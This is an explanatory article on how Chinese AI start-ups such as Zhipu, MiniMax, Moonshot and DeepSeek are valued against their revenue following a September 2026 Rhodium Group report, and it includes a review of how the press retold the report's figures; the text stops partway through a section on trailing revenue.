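# Valuations of Chinese AI start-ups against their revenue after Rhodium Group's 2026 report

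## How is a young AI company valued against its revenue, and which companies are at issue?

Several Chinese start-ups that develop AI models are valued at tens of billions of dollars, though their revenue is still small. Investors usually assess such a company by dividing its value by its revenue. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that some Chinese developers were valued more highly relative to their revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic, the American makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Both numbers are less certain than they seem, because the value is based on the price of a small number of shares and "revenue" may mean last month's sales or last year's.

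### Where a valuation comes from

A valuation is a price for the whole company, though buyers rarely pay it. For a listed company, one whose shares trade on a stock exchange, the valuation is its market capitalization, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence. Most of those shares do not change hands on a given day, and some cannot, because early holders often agree not to sell for a period after the listing, called a lock-up. The shares that can be traded are called the free float.

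Zhipu, one of the Chinese developers, is an extreme case. Lee reported in *From scarcity to execution* that its shares briefly reached HK$1,993 in Hong Kong on May 29, 2026, which valued the company at more than HK$880 billion ($112 billion). That implies roughly 440 million shares. Two weeks later, Lee counted only about 11.74 million as freely tradable, under 3% of the total. The market capitalization includes the other 97% at HK$1,993 a share, although their owners could hardly have got that price if they had all tried to sell at once.

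A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation comes from its last funding round, when investors bought newly issued shares. Suppose a firm sells new shares to a venture fund for $300 million, and those shares then make up 5% of the company. That price values the whole company at $6 billion. This is the "post-money" valuation; the "pre-money" valuation, which excludes the new cash, is $5.7 billion. Reports of funding rounds use both. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised a record $7.4 billion in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6% of the company, according to the corporate-data firm WireScreen (2026), and the paper value of his stake depends on the price the new investors paid for their shares.

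New shares sold in private rounds also often carry better terms than the old ones. Before MiniMax, a third developer, went public, its investors held convertible redeemable preferred shares, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). "Redeemable" means that the holder can ask for the money back under certain conditions. Employees with ordinary shares have no such protection, so an ordinary share is worth less than a preferred one, and multiplying the preferred price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value. The size of the overstatement depends on terms that private companies rarely publish. MiniMax's listing removed this source of overstatement by converting the preferred shares into ordinary ones.

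Analysts can value a company that has no recent funding round by comparing it with similar listed companies. A ranking of Chinese AI firms covered in Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) valued unlisted companies either this way or by their latest round. Such comparisons tie private valuations to the stock market, so a jump in the price of a few million Zhipu shares can raise a private rival's estimated value.

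### Why revenue, and which revenue

Investors would normally compare an established company's valuation with its profit, but the listed Chinese start-ups are losing money, so that ratio is meaningless for them. MiniMax's accounts for the first half of 2026 report revenue of $116.6 million. Serving customers cost $95.8 million, leaving a gross profit of $20.8 million and a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 17.9%. The gross margin excludes research and development, which cost another $296.9 million, two and a half times revenue, and includes spending on training new models. After selling, administration and some smaller items, MiniMax lost $358.0 million in the half-year.

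Even the size of a loss can mislead. MiniMax lost $402.2 million in the first half of 2025, but $253.9 million of that came from a change in the book value of its financial liabilities, chiefly the preferred shares, which were treated as debt. When MiniMax became more valuable, so did the shares, and the company recorded the increase as a loss.

So investors look at revenue and hope that profit comes later. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that they treat Chinese model-makers the same way. They reason that a few winners could become the next generation of global infrastructure companies, according to the text of the article reposted by Global Neighbours. On that view, a company's loss this year matters less than how fast it is gaining customers.

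The usual measure of that speed is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) describes it as a way to track subscription businesses. It suits them because most people who pay for a subscription in August also pay in September. But AI developers earn much of their money by selling access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model, and they usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. A customer who doubles its use this month may halve it next month without cancelling anything, so ARR for these sales rests more on an assumption of continued use than on a contract.

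ARR also depends on the length of the period used to calculate it. Zhipu's API business had an ARR of $1.6 billion in August 2026 when annualizing the month's revenue and $2 billion when annualizing the latest week's, according to Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). For a business growing that fast, a shorter period gives a higher figure, but it also gives more weight to a single good week.

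Trailing revenue, the more conservative figure, is what a company booked over a past period, usually its last financial year. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives $79 million for 2025, but that figure is already out of date. Adding revenue from the first half of 2026 and subtracting revenue from the first half of 2025 gives about $165 million for the twelve months to June 2026, more than double the 2025 total.

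Dividing a company's valuation by either kind of revenue gives a revenue multiple. The invented firm, valued at $6 billion, now earns $10 million a month, so its ARR is $120 million and its valuation is 50 times ARR. It earned $30 million last year, so its valuation is also 200 times trailing revenue. The second multiple is four times the first because the firm's monthly revenue has grown from an average of $2.5 million last year to $10 million now. If sales hold at $10 million a month for another year and the valuation stays the same, trailing revenue will reach $120 million and both multiples will be 50. If a couple of large customers leave and sales fall to $5 million a month, the same valuation will be 100 times ARR.

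The choice of revenue period can change which of two companies looks more expensive. At the end of 2025, Asia Tech Review's *China's top AI startups aren't making much money at all* (2025) put MiniMax's valuation at $4 billion and Anthropic's at $183 billion. In 2024, MiniMax's revenue was $30.5 million and Anthropic's was reportedly $1 billion, which puts MiniMax at about 131 times trailing revenue and Anthropic at 183 times. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was reportedly as much as $9 billion, and on that year's figures MiniMax was at about 51 times revenue and Anthropic at about 20. Both calculations use the same valuations, and the order reverses because Anthropic's revenue grew faster.

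A revenue multiple also doesn't reflect the cost of earning the revenue. Two firms that are each worth $6 billion and have an ARR of $120 million are both valued at 50 times ARR. If one has a gross margin of 20% and the other 60%, the first keeps $24 million a year after serving its customers and the second keeps $72 million. A buyer of the first therefore pays three times as much for each dollar left to cover research. A company's margin can also change over time. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that Zhipu's fell from 50.0% to 26.4% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its revenue grew fivefold. The company had shifted from installing software on customers' own machines, which left it a good margin, to running the models itself and paying for the computing.

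### The four start-ups

Zhipu, the oldest of the four, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and makes the GLM family of models. It is called Z.ai abroad and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its shares have traded there as "Z.AI" since July 17, 2026, a change announced in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). Its main customers used to be large enterprises and public institutions that ran the models on their own premises, but in the first half of 2026, 86.5% of revenue came from developers and companies using its API and open platform, mainly to write software.

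Former researchers at the computer-vision company SenseTime founded MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021, and it listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. MiniMax started with consumer products such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, and consumer products still made up 69.7% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, businesses and developers accounted for 63.4% of revenue, and customers outside mainland China for 60.8%.

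Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. It was founded in 2023, according to the start-up directory NeuronFeed, and was still private when Rhodium made its comparison. Developers abroad are very important to Moonshot, and Huxiu reports that Kimi earns more outside China than inside. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) describes a Chinese investor who, driving south from San Francisco's airport in August 2026, passed a Kimi billboard among the advertisements for American coding tools.

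DeepSeek was also founded in 2023, and its first money came from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It sells API access to developers. Around the end of 2025, The Information still described DeepSeek as fully funded by High-Flyer, its parent, which means no outside funding round had put a value on the company. China Money Network reported that by September 2026 it was preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

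All four companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers use these models heavily. At one point in mid-July 2026, each company had a model in the top ten on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models from many suppliers (Fortune, 2026).

### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance and Alibaba, the other big names in Chinese AI, do not fit this kind of comparison because AI is only part of their business. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba, which BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) groups with the large online commerce companies, develops the Qwen models through its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud. Both sell a good deal of AI. iFeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) lists them with the four start-ups and the video-app company Kuaishou as the seven developers whose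 AI revenue Rhodium added up.

A group's AI revenue can be included in such a total, but a multiple is harder to calculate because the valuation covers the whole group. ByteDance's valuation in private share deals had reached $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to Asia Tech Review, and buyers at that price were paying for video apps and advertising as well as AI. Dividing that valuation by AI revenue alone would produce a huge, meaningless multiple, while dividing it by all of ByteDance's revenue would give a sensible multiple for the whole group rather than its AI business. A fair multiple would need a separate valuation of the AI unit, which neither the group's share price nor its last funding round provides. The ranking that Xinhua covered excluded ByteDance on the ground that AI is not its core business.

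The older businesses also help the groups pay for AI. Alibaba can put money from online shopping into data centers, although Rhodium Group warns that weak household spending in China is squeezing that source. Zhipu and MiniMax have no older business to draw on, as The Information pointed out before they listed, and they cover their losses largely by selling shares and borrowing. Alibaba is also MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6% by WireScreen's count. The start-ups buy much of their computing power from the big cloud groups, so part of what they spend on serving customers becomes revenue for their competitors.

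## What did Rhodium Group report in September 2026?

Rhodium Group published *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, on September 17, 2026. Tian builds indicators of stress in China's financial system, according to Rhodium Group's profile *Endeavour Tian*, and Wright is a partner at the firm. With Anthropic's stock market listing approaching, they wrote, investors were watching how American companies fund AI but had given little attention to how Chinese companies do. The paper aims to trace where the Chinese money comes from and judge how long it can last. Its comparison of valuations with revenue bears on the main takeaway but is not listed among the key takeaways itself.

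### Spending and the stock market

Tian and Wright expected Chinese spending on AI infrastructure, such as data centers and chips, to rise 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by another 39% in 2027. They put American data center investment in 2026 at around $800 billion, nearly six times the Chinese figure for that year. A chip shortage had held Chinese spending back, but supplies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and from Nvidia were improving.

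The other constraint is paying for the chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of 170 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was negative 16 billion yuan. Tian and Wright also expected the state to keep investing more in chips than in the companies that develop models. They concluded that further expansion "likely depends upon equity market conditions", meaning investors' willingness to keep buying shares.

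This conclusion fits the start-ups better than the cloud groups and telephone companies, which do most of the spending and can also use bank loans and cash from their older businesses. According to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from investors in the first eight months of 2026. That is about seven times their combined ARR. Huxiu also reports that Wright told CNBC that China's leading AI developers would rely heavily on a strong stock market.

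### Thirteen companies for spending, seven for revenue

The spending and revenue figures cover different companies. For spending and financing, Rhodium Group surveyed 13 firms:

- the cloud groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the telephone companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax
- the data center operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

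Rhodium calls all 13 companies "listed", although Huawei's shares do not trade on any exchange. ByteDance is not one of the 13, yet Tian and Wright name its investment plan as the largest contributor to this year's increase. The 932 billion yuan therefore seems to include investment by at least one company outside the survey.

The revenue comparison covers seven developers: the four start-ups, ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling. Only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are in both the spending and revenue groups. The ratio of the $139 billion of spending to the seven developers' revenue, about 13 to 1, means little because the spending includes China Mobile's data centers but the revenue excludes China Mobile's sales.

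iFeng presents the seven developers as the companies that the report studied, and infers that infrastructure spending is growing faster than revenue from models. The growth rates in the same article suggest the opposite. Spending was due to double in 2026, while Zhipu's ARR rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. The gap between spending and revenue is very large, but for these developers revenue was growing faster.

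### The revenue table

The revenue figures and multiples below come from press accounts of the report. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) took its figures from CNBC, and China Money Network summarized that article, so the two count as one account. iFeng and Huxiu give more detail, including the total for the seven developers.

| Developer | ARR | Month of the figure (2026) |
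|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about $4.0 billion | July |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion | August |
| Zhipu | about $1.6 billion | August |
| Moonshot | about $1.0 billion | not given |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | August |
| DeepSeek | about $0.5 billion | not given |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | about $0.4 billion, by subtraction | March |
| **All seven** | **about $10.7 billion** | **March to August** |
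| OpenAI | about $40 billion | August |
| Anthropic | about $65 billion | July |

None of these accounts gives an amount for Kuaishou. The $0.4 billion is the total minus the other six amounts, which are rounded, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The months for the American companies come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a post for the research group Epoch AI that gives the same revenue figures as Rhodium.

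The seven Chinese developers together earned 10.2% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. That percentage is approximate because the revenue figures come from different months. According to Huxiu, the ARR of Zhipu's API business rose from nearly $1 billion in July to $1.6 billion in August, so Zhipu's figure would have been little more than half as large a month earlier. Kuaishou's figure for Kling dates from March, five months before Zhipu's. Even if Kling's revenue had tripled since then, the Chinese total would have been about 11% of the American one.

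Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only its share of such a sale, as a footnote in the Epoch AI post explains. Rhodium's $65 billion for Anthropic therefore uses a broader definition of revenue than its $40 billion for OpenAI.

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba don't cover all of their AI business. Zhang, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, describes a later Epoch AI comparison that uses the same figures, $4 billion and $2.4 billion, and notes that they mainly cover models sold as a service. The table doesn't include Tencent. Tencent credits AI with improving its advertising business, but it reports the extra money as advertising revenue.

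Because of these omissions, a tenth is a rough estimate, but they are too small to close the gap. The Chinese total would have to double, rising by $10.7 billion, to reach even a fifth of the American total.

ByteDance and Alibaba accounted for $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion. The four start-ups had a combined ARR of about $3.9 billion, less than 4% of that of the two American companies. The high multiples apply to three of those start-ups, which investors valued at roughly $200 billion in total against a combined ARR of $3.1 billion.

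### How the multiples work out

iFeng and Huxiu give the same five multiples of ARR. The table sets them beside the valuations that other articles report and divides each valuation by the ARR in the revenue table.

| Company | Rhodium's multiple of ARR | Valuation | Valuation divided by ARR (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 | about $965 billion, last funding round | 965 ÷ 65 = 15 |
| OpenAI | 34 | $852 billion, funding round in March | 852 ÷ 40 = 21 |
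| Zhipu | 46 | about $74 billion, market capitalization implied by the multiple | 74 ÷ 1.6 = 46 |
| Moonshot | 50 | $50 billion, reported for August | 50 ÷ 1.0 = 50 |
| DeepSeek | 163 | $74 billion, reported in September | 74 ÷ 0.5 = 148 |

Only Moonshot's multiple follows directly from the published numbers.

Given the revenue in the table, valuation-to-revenue multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic imply that each company is worth about $1.4 trillion. But Caixin Global reported a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI in its March round, and Huxiu's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation in its last round at about $965 billion.

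The multiples do fit if Rhodium divided those valuations by older revenue. Caixin Global put Anthropic's ARR at about $45 billion in May, which gives a multiple of 21 at a valuation of $965 billion. A multiple of 34 for OpenAI implies an ARR of $25 billion, which is plausible for March because figures from You and Bye imply that OpenAI began the year at about $21 billion and passed $40 billion by August. This is an inference, because the press accounts do not explain how Rhodium calculated the multiples.

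If it is right, the five multiples use revenue from different dates. The American multiples divide a spring valuation by spring revenue, which at least matches the price with the sales investors could see when they paid it. The Chinese multiples use summer revenue. Using summer revenue for all five lowers OpenAI's multiple to 21 times ARR and Anthropic's to 15, and makes Moonshot's more than twice OpenAI's instead of one and a half times. This comparison overstates the difference if investors would have paid more for OpenAI in August than in March, which seems likely because its sales had grown by more than half.

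**Zhipu.** The accounts give Zhipu's multiple but not the market capitalization used to calculate it, so the $74 billion in the table is 46 times $1.6 billion. Huxiu's September 2 figure, which put Zhipu at 36 times its latest ARR, allows a rough check. If that ARR was the $2 billion calculated from the most recent week's sales, Zhipu was worth about $72 billion, or 45 times $1.6 billion.

China Money Network reports a higher ARR for Zhipu, $1.8 billion, which it says the company disclosed to investors. The $1.6 billion may cover only the API business, but including the rest of Zhipu would explain little of the difference. The rest brought in 13.5% of the company's 954 million yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $40 million a year, which would raise the ARR only to $1.64 billion.

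Timing is a better explanation, because the $1.8 billion is between the figures for all of August and for the latest week, and Zhang reports the same figure as of September. The multiple of 46 probably goes with the August figure, because a market capitalization of $74 billion is about 41 times an ARR of $1.8 billion.

China Money Network reported a $74 billion valuation and $500 million ARR for DeepSeek, which give a multiple of 148. Rhodium's multiple is 163, and rounding could explain the difference. At that valuation, Rhodium's multiple implies an ARR of about $454 million, which a journalist could easily round to $500 million.

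New money could also explain it. Adding the $7.4 billion from DeepSeek's June round to $74 billion gives $81.4 billion, which is also 163 times $500 million, but this assumes that $74 billion was the pre-money valuation in that round. TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* describes $74 billion as the target for a second round, which was still under way in late September. Rounding is the simpler explanation, though the published figures are not enough to confirm either one.

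If TMTPost is right, the $74 billion was a price DeepSeek hoped to get, and no investor had yet paid it. The same article puts DeepSeek's latest ARR at about $1 billion, which would cut the multiple to 74. The highest multiple in Rhodium's comparison is the least certain because it divides a target valuation by a revenue figure so small that a few hundred million dollars more or less in sales would change the result greatly.

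Rhodium's revenue comparison includes MiniMax, but none of the press accounts gives a multiple for it. In early September, Huxiu calculated a multiple of about 20 times ARR, using an ARR of just over $800 million based on the latest week's sales, which implies a market capitalization of around $16 billion. That multiple is slightly below Rhodium's 21 for Anthropic and well below its 34 for OpenAI, so the higher valuations relative to revenue apply to three of the four Chinese start-ups.

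## What did the German and other financial press conclude from it?

The American business broadcaster CNBC reported Rhodium's figures on September 17, 2026, the day the report came out, and several later articles drew on CNBC's story instead of the report. Two of Rhodium's claims spread from that story: that some Chinese start-ups have excessive valuations, and that a shortage of funding will hold Chinese developers back. Rhodium made these claims separately, but an article on iFeng four days later linked them, warning that the valuations might make fundraising harder if the stock market also weakened.

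### Who called the valuations extreme?

CNBC's main point was the revenue gap. International Business Times retold the story the same afternoon, opening with the tenfold difference and giving the amounts as Rhodium's estimates. Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше за OpenAI*, a Ukrainian account of CNBC's story, quotes Rhodium as calling the valuations of Moonshot and DeepSeek excessive relative to revenue because their multiples of ARR were well above those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

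So Rhodium made the claim, and it was about two companies. It left out Zhipu, whose multiple is close to Moonshot's. Zhipu's rapid growth may be the reason, but that is a guess. The exact wording is also uncertain, because Finance.ua credits another Ukrainian outlet, Delo, as well as CNBC, and an English word like "stretched" could easily have become "excessive" in translation.

Moonshot declined to comment on the valuations, calling them market rumors and speculation, and DeepSeek did not reply. Moonshot's objection has some merit, because the $50 billion figure comes from press reports, not the company.

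The German investor website wallstreetONLINE covered the subject on September 19 in *Milliarden-Bewertungen, aber kaum Umsatz* ("valuations in the billions, but hardly any revenue", 2026). According to its summary, Chinese models are becoming more popular but lag far behind in revenue: "Für einige Start-ups wirken die Bewertungen deshalb bereits extrem hoch" (for some start-ups, the valuations therefore already seem extremely high).

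The summary presents this as the website's own view and does not name Rhodium. It is close to the judgement in CNBC's story two days earlier, though "some start-ups" is vaguer than "Moonshot and DeepSeek". "Extremely high" also differs slightly from "excessive", because an extremely high price can still turn out to be worth paying.

The inference from low revenue to a high valuation is weak, because a valuation is high only if investors pay a lot for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax also earns far less than the American companies, yet its multiple of revenue was no higher than Anthropic's.

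Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same story. China Money Network called DeepSeek's multiple "staggering" on September 18 and attributed the gap to different ways of making money. Chinese developers let anyone download their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access. That helps explain why the Chinese companies earn less, but not why investors value them at a higher multiple of revenue.

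On the same day, the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik published a more optimistic account, *消费者新闻与商业频道：美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026). It said the researchers believed that low profits had not deterred investors from Chinese companies, and that this ensured good growth expectations. The reasoning is backwards, since investors usually buy into a loss-making company because they already expect it to grow.

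### Who said that raising money would become harder?

According to Finance.ua, Logan Wright, the report's co-author, told CNBC that a shortage of funding would make it much harder for China's leading AI developers to grow steadily. In that account, Wright does not blame high valuations.

An article that the technology news account Bianews posted on iFeng on September 21 comes closest to the stronger claim. Bianews argues that if the valuations of Chinese AI companies keep rising much faster than their revenue and the stock market then weakens, the companies could find it harder to raise money, which would limit spending on infrastructure and model development. The warning covers Chinese AI companies in general and does not mention listings.

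It is unclear whether this is Rhodium's view or Bianews's, because the sentence has no attribution, though it comes between two others about Rhodium's findings. Part of it matches the report. Rhodium Group said the key question was how far other sources of funding could stretch, "especially if the equity market cools down". But in its key takeaways, Rhodium attributes the dependence on share sales to weak revenue and profitability, and doesn't mention valuations rising too fast. Bianews may have added that condition itself.

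Wright returned to the shortage of money in November, telling the New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than American restrictions on chip exports. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) covered the Times article, and ChinaTechNews reposted the text as *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Stan also quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

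A commentary in Fortune on October 7 also explained the problem by scarce capital. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, gave three reasons why Chinese founders need more sources of funding:

- Costs are rising. Memory chips are getting more expensive, and advertisements for AI jobs rose about twelvefold in a year.
- Outside money is scarce. Venture investment in the first quarter of 2026 came to $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States.
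- Profits are a long way off, partly because Chinese business-software companies sell mainly at home.

Yap runs the Asian business of EquitiesFirst, which lends against shares, so the firm could gain if founders looked beyond venture capital. The argument also fits smaller companies better than the four start-ups in Rhodium's comparison. All four had already raised large sums that year, and two of them, MiniMax and Moonshot, earned more abroad than in China.

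The two companies whose valuations Rhodium had questioned were still finding investors in October. On October 6, the German edition of Euronews reported in *Moonshot AI plant Hongkong-Börsengang nach Bewertung von 50 Milliarden Dollar* (2026) that Moonshot was planning a Hong Kong listing after being valued at $50 billion, and that DeepSeek was raising money. DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion, with backing from Tencent, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

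The mood was worse by the end of the month. On October 29, the Singapore broadcaster CNA wrote in *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) that a downturn had raised concerns over valuations and profitability. Analysts said this did not necessarily mean trouble for China's broader AI ambitions.

### Are investors paying in advance?

The fullest defense of the high multiples came from China. On October 10, Huxiu republished an article by Boke, who writes for the WeChat account Zhihe pro, with a note that the views were the author's own. Boke starts from Rhodium's figures, which show that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for between $0.04 and $0.50, while the most expensive version of Claude costs about $2 to $4. The figures also show that investors nonetheless pay more for each dollar of revenue the Chinese models bring in.

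Boke's explanation is that people can use a Chinese model without its developer earning revenue. A company that uses Kimi may pay Amazon's cloud business, and a programmer who runs DeepSeek's model on their own machine may pay DeepSeek nothing. Rhodium had reported that outside cloud platforms usually pay no license fee to the developers of the Chinese open-weight models they host. Boke adds that investors expect some of this use to produce revenue later, through business contracts, subscriptions or a share of the cloud platforms' sales. On this view, the stock market and private investors are funding the developers in advance of revenue from customers.

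Boke cites a Reuters report from August 26 that Moonshot was discussing revenue sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from selling its Kimi K3 model. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still had to agree on how to audit the number of tokens used.

Boke notes that Moonshot's valuation grew faster than its revenue, and does not claim that the multiples prove the companies are worth their valuations. The article compares the developers with Amazon and Uber, which also lost money for years while they grew, but points out that, unlike them, an AI developer has to start paying for its next model before the current one has earned back its cost. More users also mean a larger computing bill, so a successful model can leave its developer shorter of cash for a while.

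Boke therefore sees a high valuation as useful to the developer, because it gives the company more time. Bianews worried about what would happen if the market stopped supporting such valuations. The two views are compatible, because a company that benefits from investors' optimism while depending on their money suffers when that optimism fades.

The argument is plausible for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it doesn't explain why the four start-ups' multiples differ so much. If unpaid use were the main reason for high multiples, MiniMax should have one too, because many developers use its open-weight models. But its multiple is less than half of Moonshot's. The argument is also hard to test for now, because almost any valuation looks reasonable if enough of today's free use eventually becomes revenue. The outcome of Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies would be early evidence.

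In another Huxiu article, published on November 3, the AI research group of the TOP Innovation Zone Research Institute was more doubtful that the developers would collect this money. The group accepted the tenfold revenue gap but argued that model developers struggle to charge for heavy use, and that the value goes to cloud services, chips and business abroad. If that continues, investors in the developers are paying in advance for revenue that other companies will receive.

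### What changed in the retelling?

Sputnik's article has the most serious errors. According to its headline, American AI companies earn "tens of times" as much as their Chinese competitors, but the article correctly quotes the study as putting combined Chinese revenue at about 10% of the American figure. The headline is wrong for combined revenue, which was the subject of the study, though it would be true of some individual pairs, since OpenAI's ARR is about 40 times Moonshot's and 80 times DeepSeek's.

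Sputnik also presents the ARR figures as 2025 revenue. It gives MiniMax's revenue as $800 million, when the company's actual revenue that year was $79 million. A reader who divided MiniMax's valuation by the wrong figure would get about a tenth of the true ratio of valuation to 2025 revenue. The article also gives Zhipu's revenue as $1 billion, the amount other accounts give for Moonshot, and leaves Moonshot out of its list.

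Some of the smaller changes affect the source of a figure or the recipient of funding. China Money Network wrote that Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek "reported" their ARR, although CNBC had presented those figures as Rhodium's estimates. Finance.ua wrote that Chinese AI labs more often attract state funding, which covers over 60% of investment in chips and servers. The 60% applies to companies that make chips and servers, but Finance.ua's wording suggests that the state covers much of the labs' costs.

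Some of the coverage also got dates and totals wrong. iFeng compares the negative free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the first half of 2026 with 170 billion yuan "a year ago", but that figure covers all of 2025. Huxiu's summary above Boke's article dates the 932 billion yuan of infrastructure spending to 2025 instead of 2026. It also gives 179 billion yuan as the equity funding for all of Chinese AI, although the article correctly attributes that amount to the four start-ups. The whole sector had received 282 billion yuan by August 21, according to iFeng.

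EconoTimes' November article *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* counts six companies where Rhodium counted seven. The number six probably comes from the later Epoch AI comparison that Zhang described, which used many of the same figures, rather than from an error. Calling the total "annual revenue" is still misleading, because it is ARR.

The most quotable figure in the later coverage is that AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The reposted text of Stan's article attributes the figure to Rhodium and says the labs are among the 13 companies whose spending Rhodium surveyed. But the percentage matches the combined revenue of all seven developers divided by the spending total, and developers outside the 13 account for more than half of that revenue.

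## Do the multiples hold under other measures of revenue?

Some of the rankings change under other measures of revenue. DeepSeek has by far the highest multiple, but that depends on one uncertain revenue estimate. Zhipu still has a higher multiple than OpenAI and Anthropic on every measure, and so does Moonshot on ARR, the only measure available for it. MiniMax's multiple is about the same as Anthropic's on ARR but more than three times as high on gross profit.

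The table changes the revenue figure but keeps each valuation fixed: $74 billion each for DeepSeek and Zhipu, $50 billion for Moonshot, $15.6 billion for MiniMax, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. The original multiples are those iFeng took from Rhodium's report, except MiniMax's, which comes from Huxiu's September 2 analysis. A dash means the necessary figures are missing.

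| Company | Original multiple of ARR | Multiple of ARR, other estimates | Multiple of 2025 trailing revenue | Multiple of trailing revenue, year to June 2026 | Original multiple ÷ gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | 74 | – | – | 362 |
| Moonshot | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Zhipu | 46 | 37 to 41 | about 690 | about 330 | 177 |
| MiniMax | 20 | 20 | about 197 | about 95 | 111 |
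| OpenAI | 34 | 21 | roughly 73 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 21 | 15 | roughly 265 | – | 32 |

### Other estimates of ARR

DeepSeek's multiple changes the most. Zhang reported in October that Epoch AI put the company's annualized revenue at about $1 billion, compared with $500 million in China Money Network's account. The Epoch AI estimate lowers the multiple to 74, as does a similar figure from TMTPost. Huxiu had already given a multiple of just under 70, which requires an ARR of at least $1.06 billion.

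Both revenue figures could be right for different months, though this is a guess because the press accounts give no month for the $500 million. From August, DeepSeek raised its API prices by roughly three to twelve times at peak hours, and Huxiu reported no marked fall in use. The price of a million output tokens from its V4 Pro model, for instance, went from $0.87 to $3.96. An estimate based on July sales would have been out of date within weeks. At 74 times ARR, DeepSeek still has the highest multiple of the six companies, but it is only about one and a half times Moonshot's instead of more than three times.

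Epoch AI's figure for Moonshot, about $1 billion, matches Rhodium's, but the multiple again depends heavily on which month's ARR is used. Huxiu put Moonshot's ARR at about $300 million in June, before the company released its Kimi K3 model in July. Dividing the August valuation of $50 billion by June's ARR would give a multiple of 167, slightly higher than DeepSeek's original multiple.

Zhipu's three recent ARR figures of $1.6 billion, $1.8 billion and $2 billion give multiples of 46, 41 and 37, all well above OpenAI's 21 on summer revenue.

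Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), Epoch AI and Rhodium all put MiniMax's August ARR at $800 million, but its valuation is less certain. Its shares stood at HK$314 ($40.07) at midday on August 27, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue*. The share price and market value that Lee reported for late May imply about 310 million shares. At the August 27 price, that would make the company worth $12.4 billion, or 15.5 times ARR.

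Huxiu's $15.6 billion market value for MiniMax, published less than a week later, would be correct only if the share price were about a quarter higher or there were more shares than in May. Either way, MiniMax's multiple is between about 15 and 20, similar to Anthropic's 15 to 21, so it isn't "extreme" on this measure.

### Revenue already booked

Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts, so their trailing revenue doesn't have to be estimated. Zhipu booked 724 million yuan in 2025, which Lee converts to $107 million. A market capitalization of $74 billion is about 690 times that revenue. In April, Fortune (2026) converted the same amount to $104.8 million, which barely changes the multiple.

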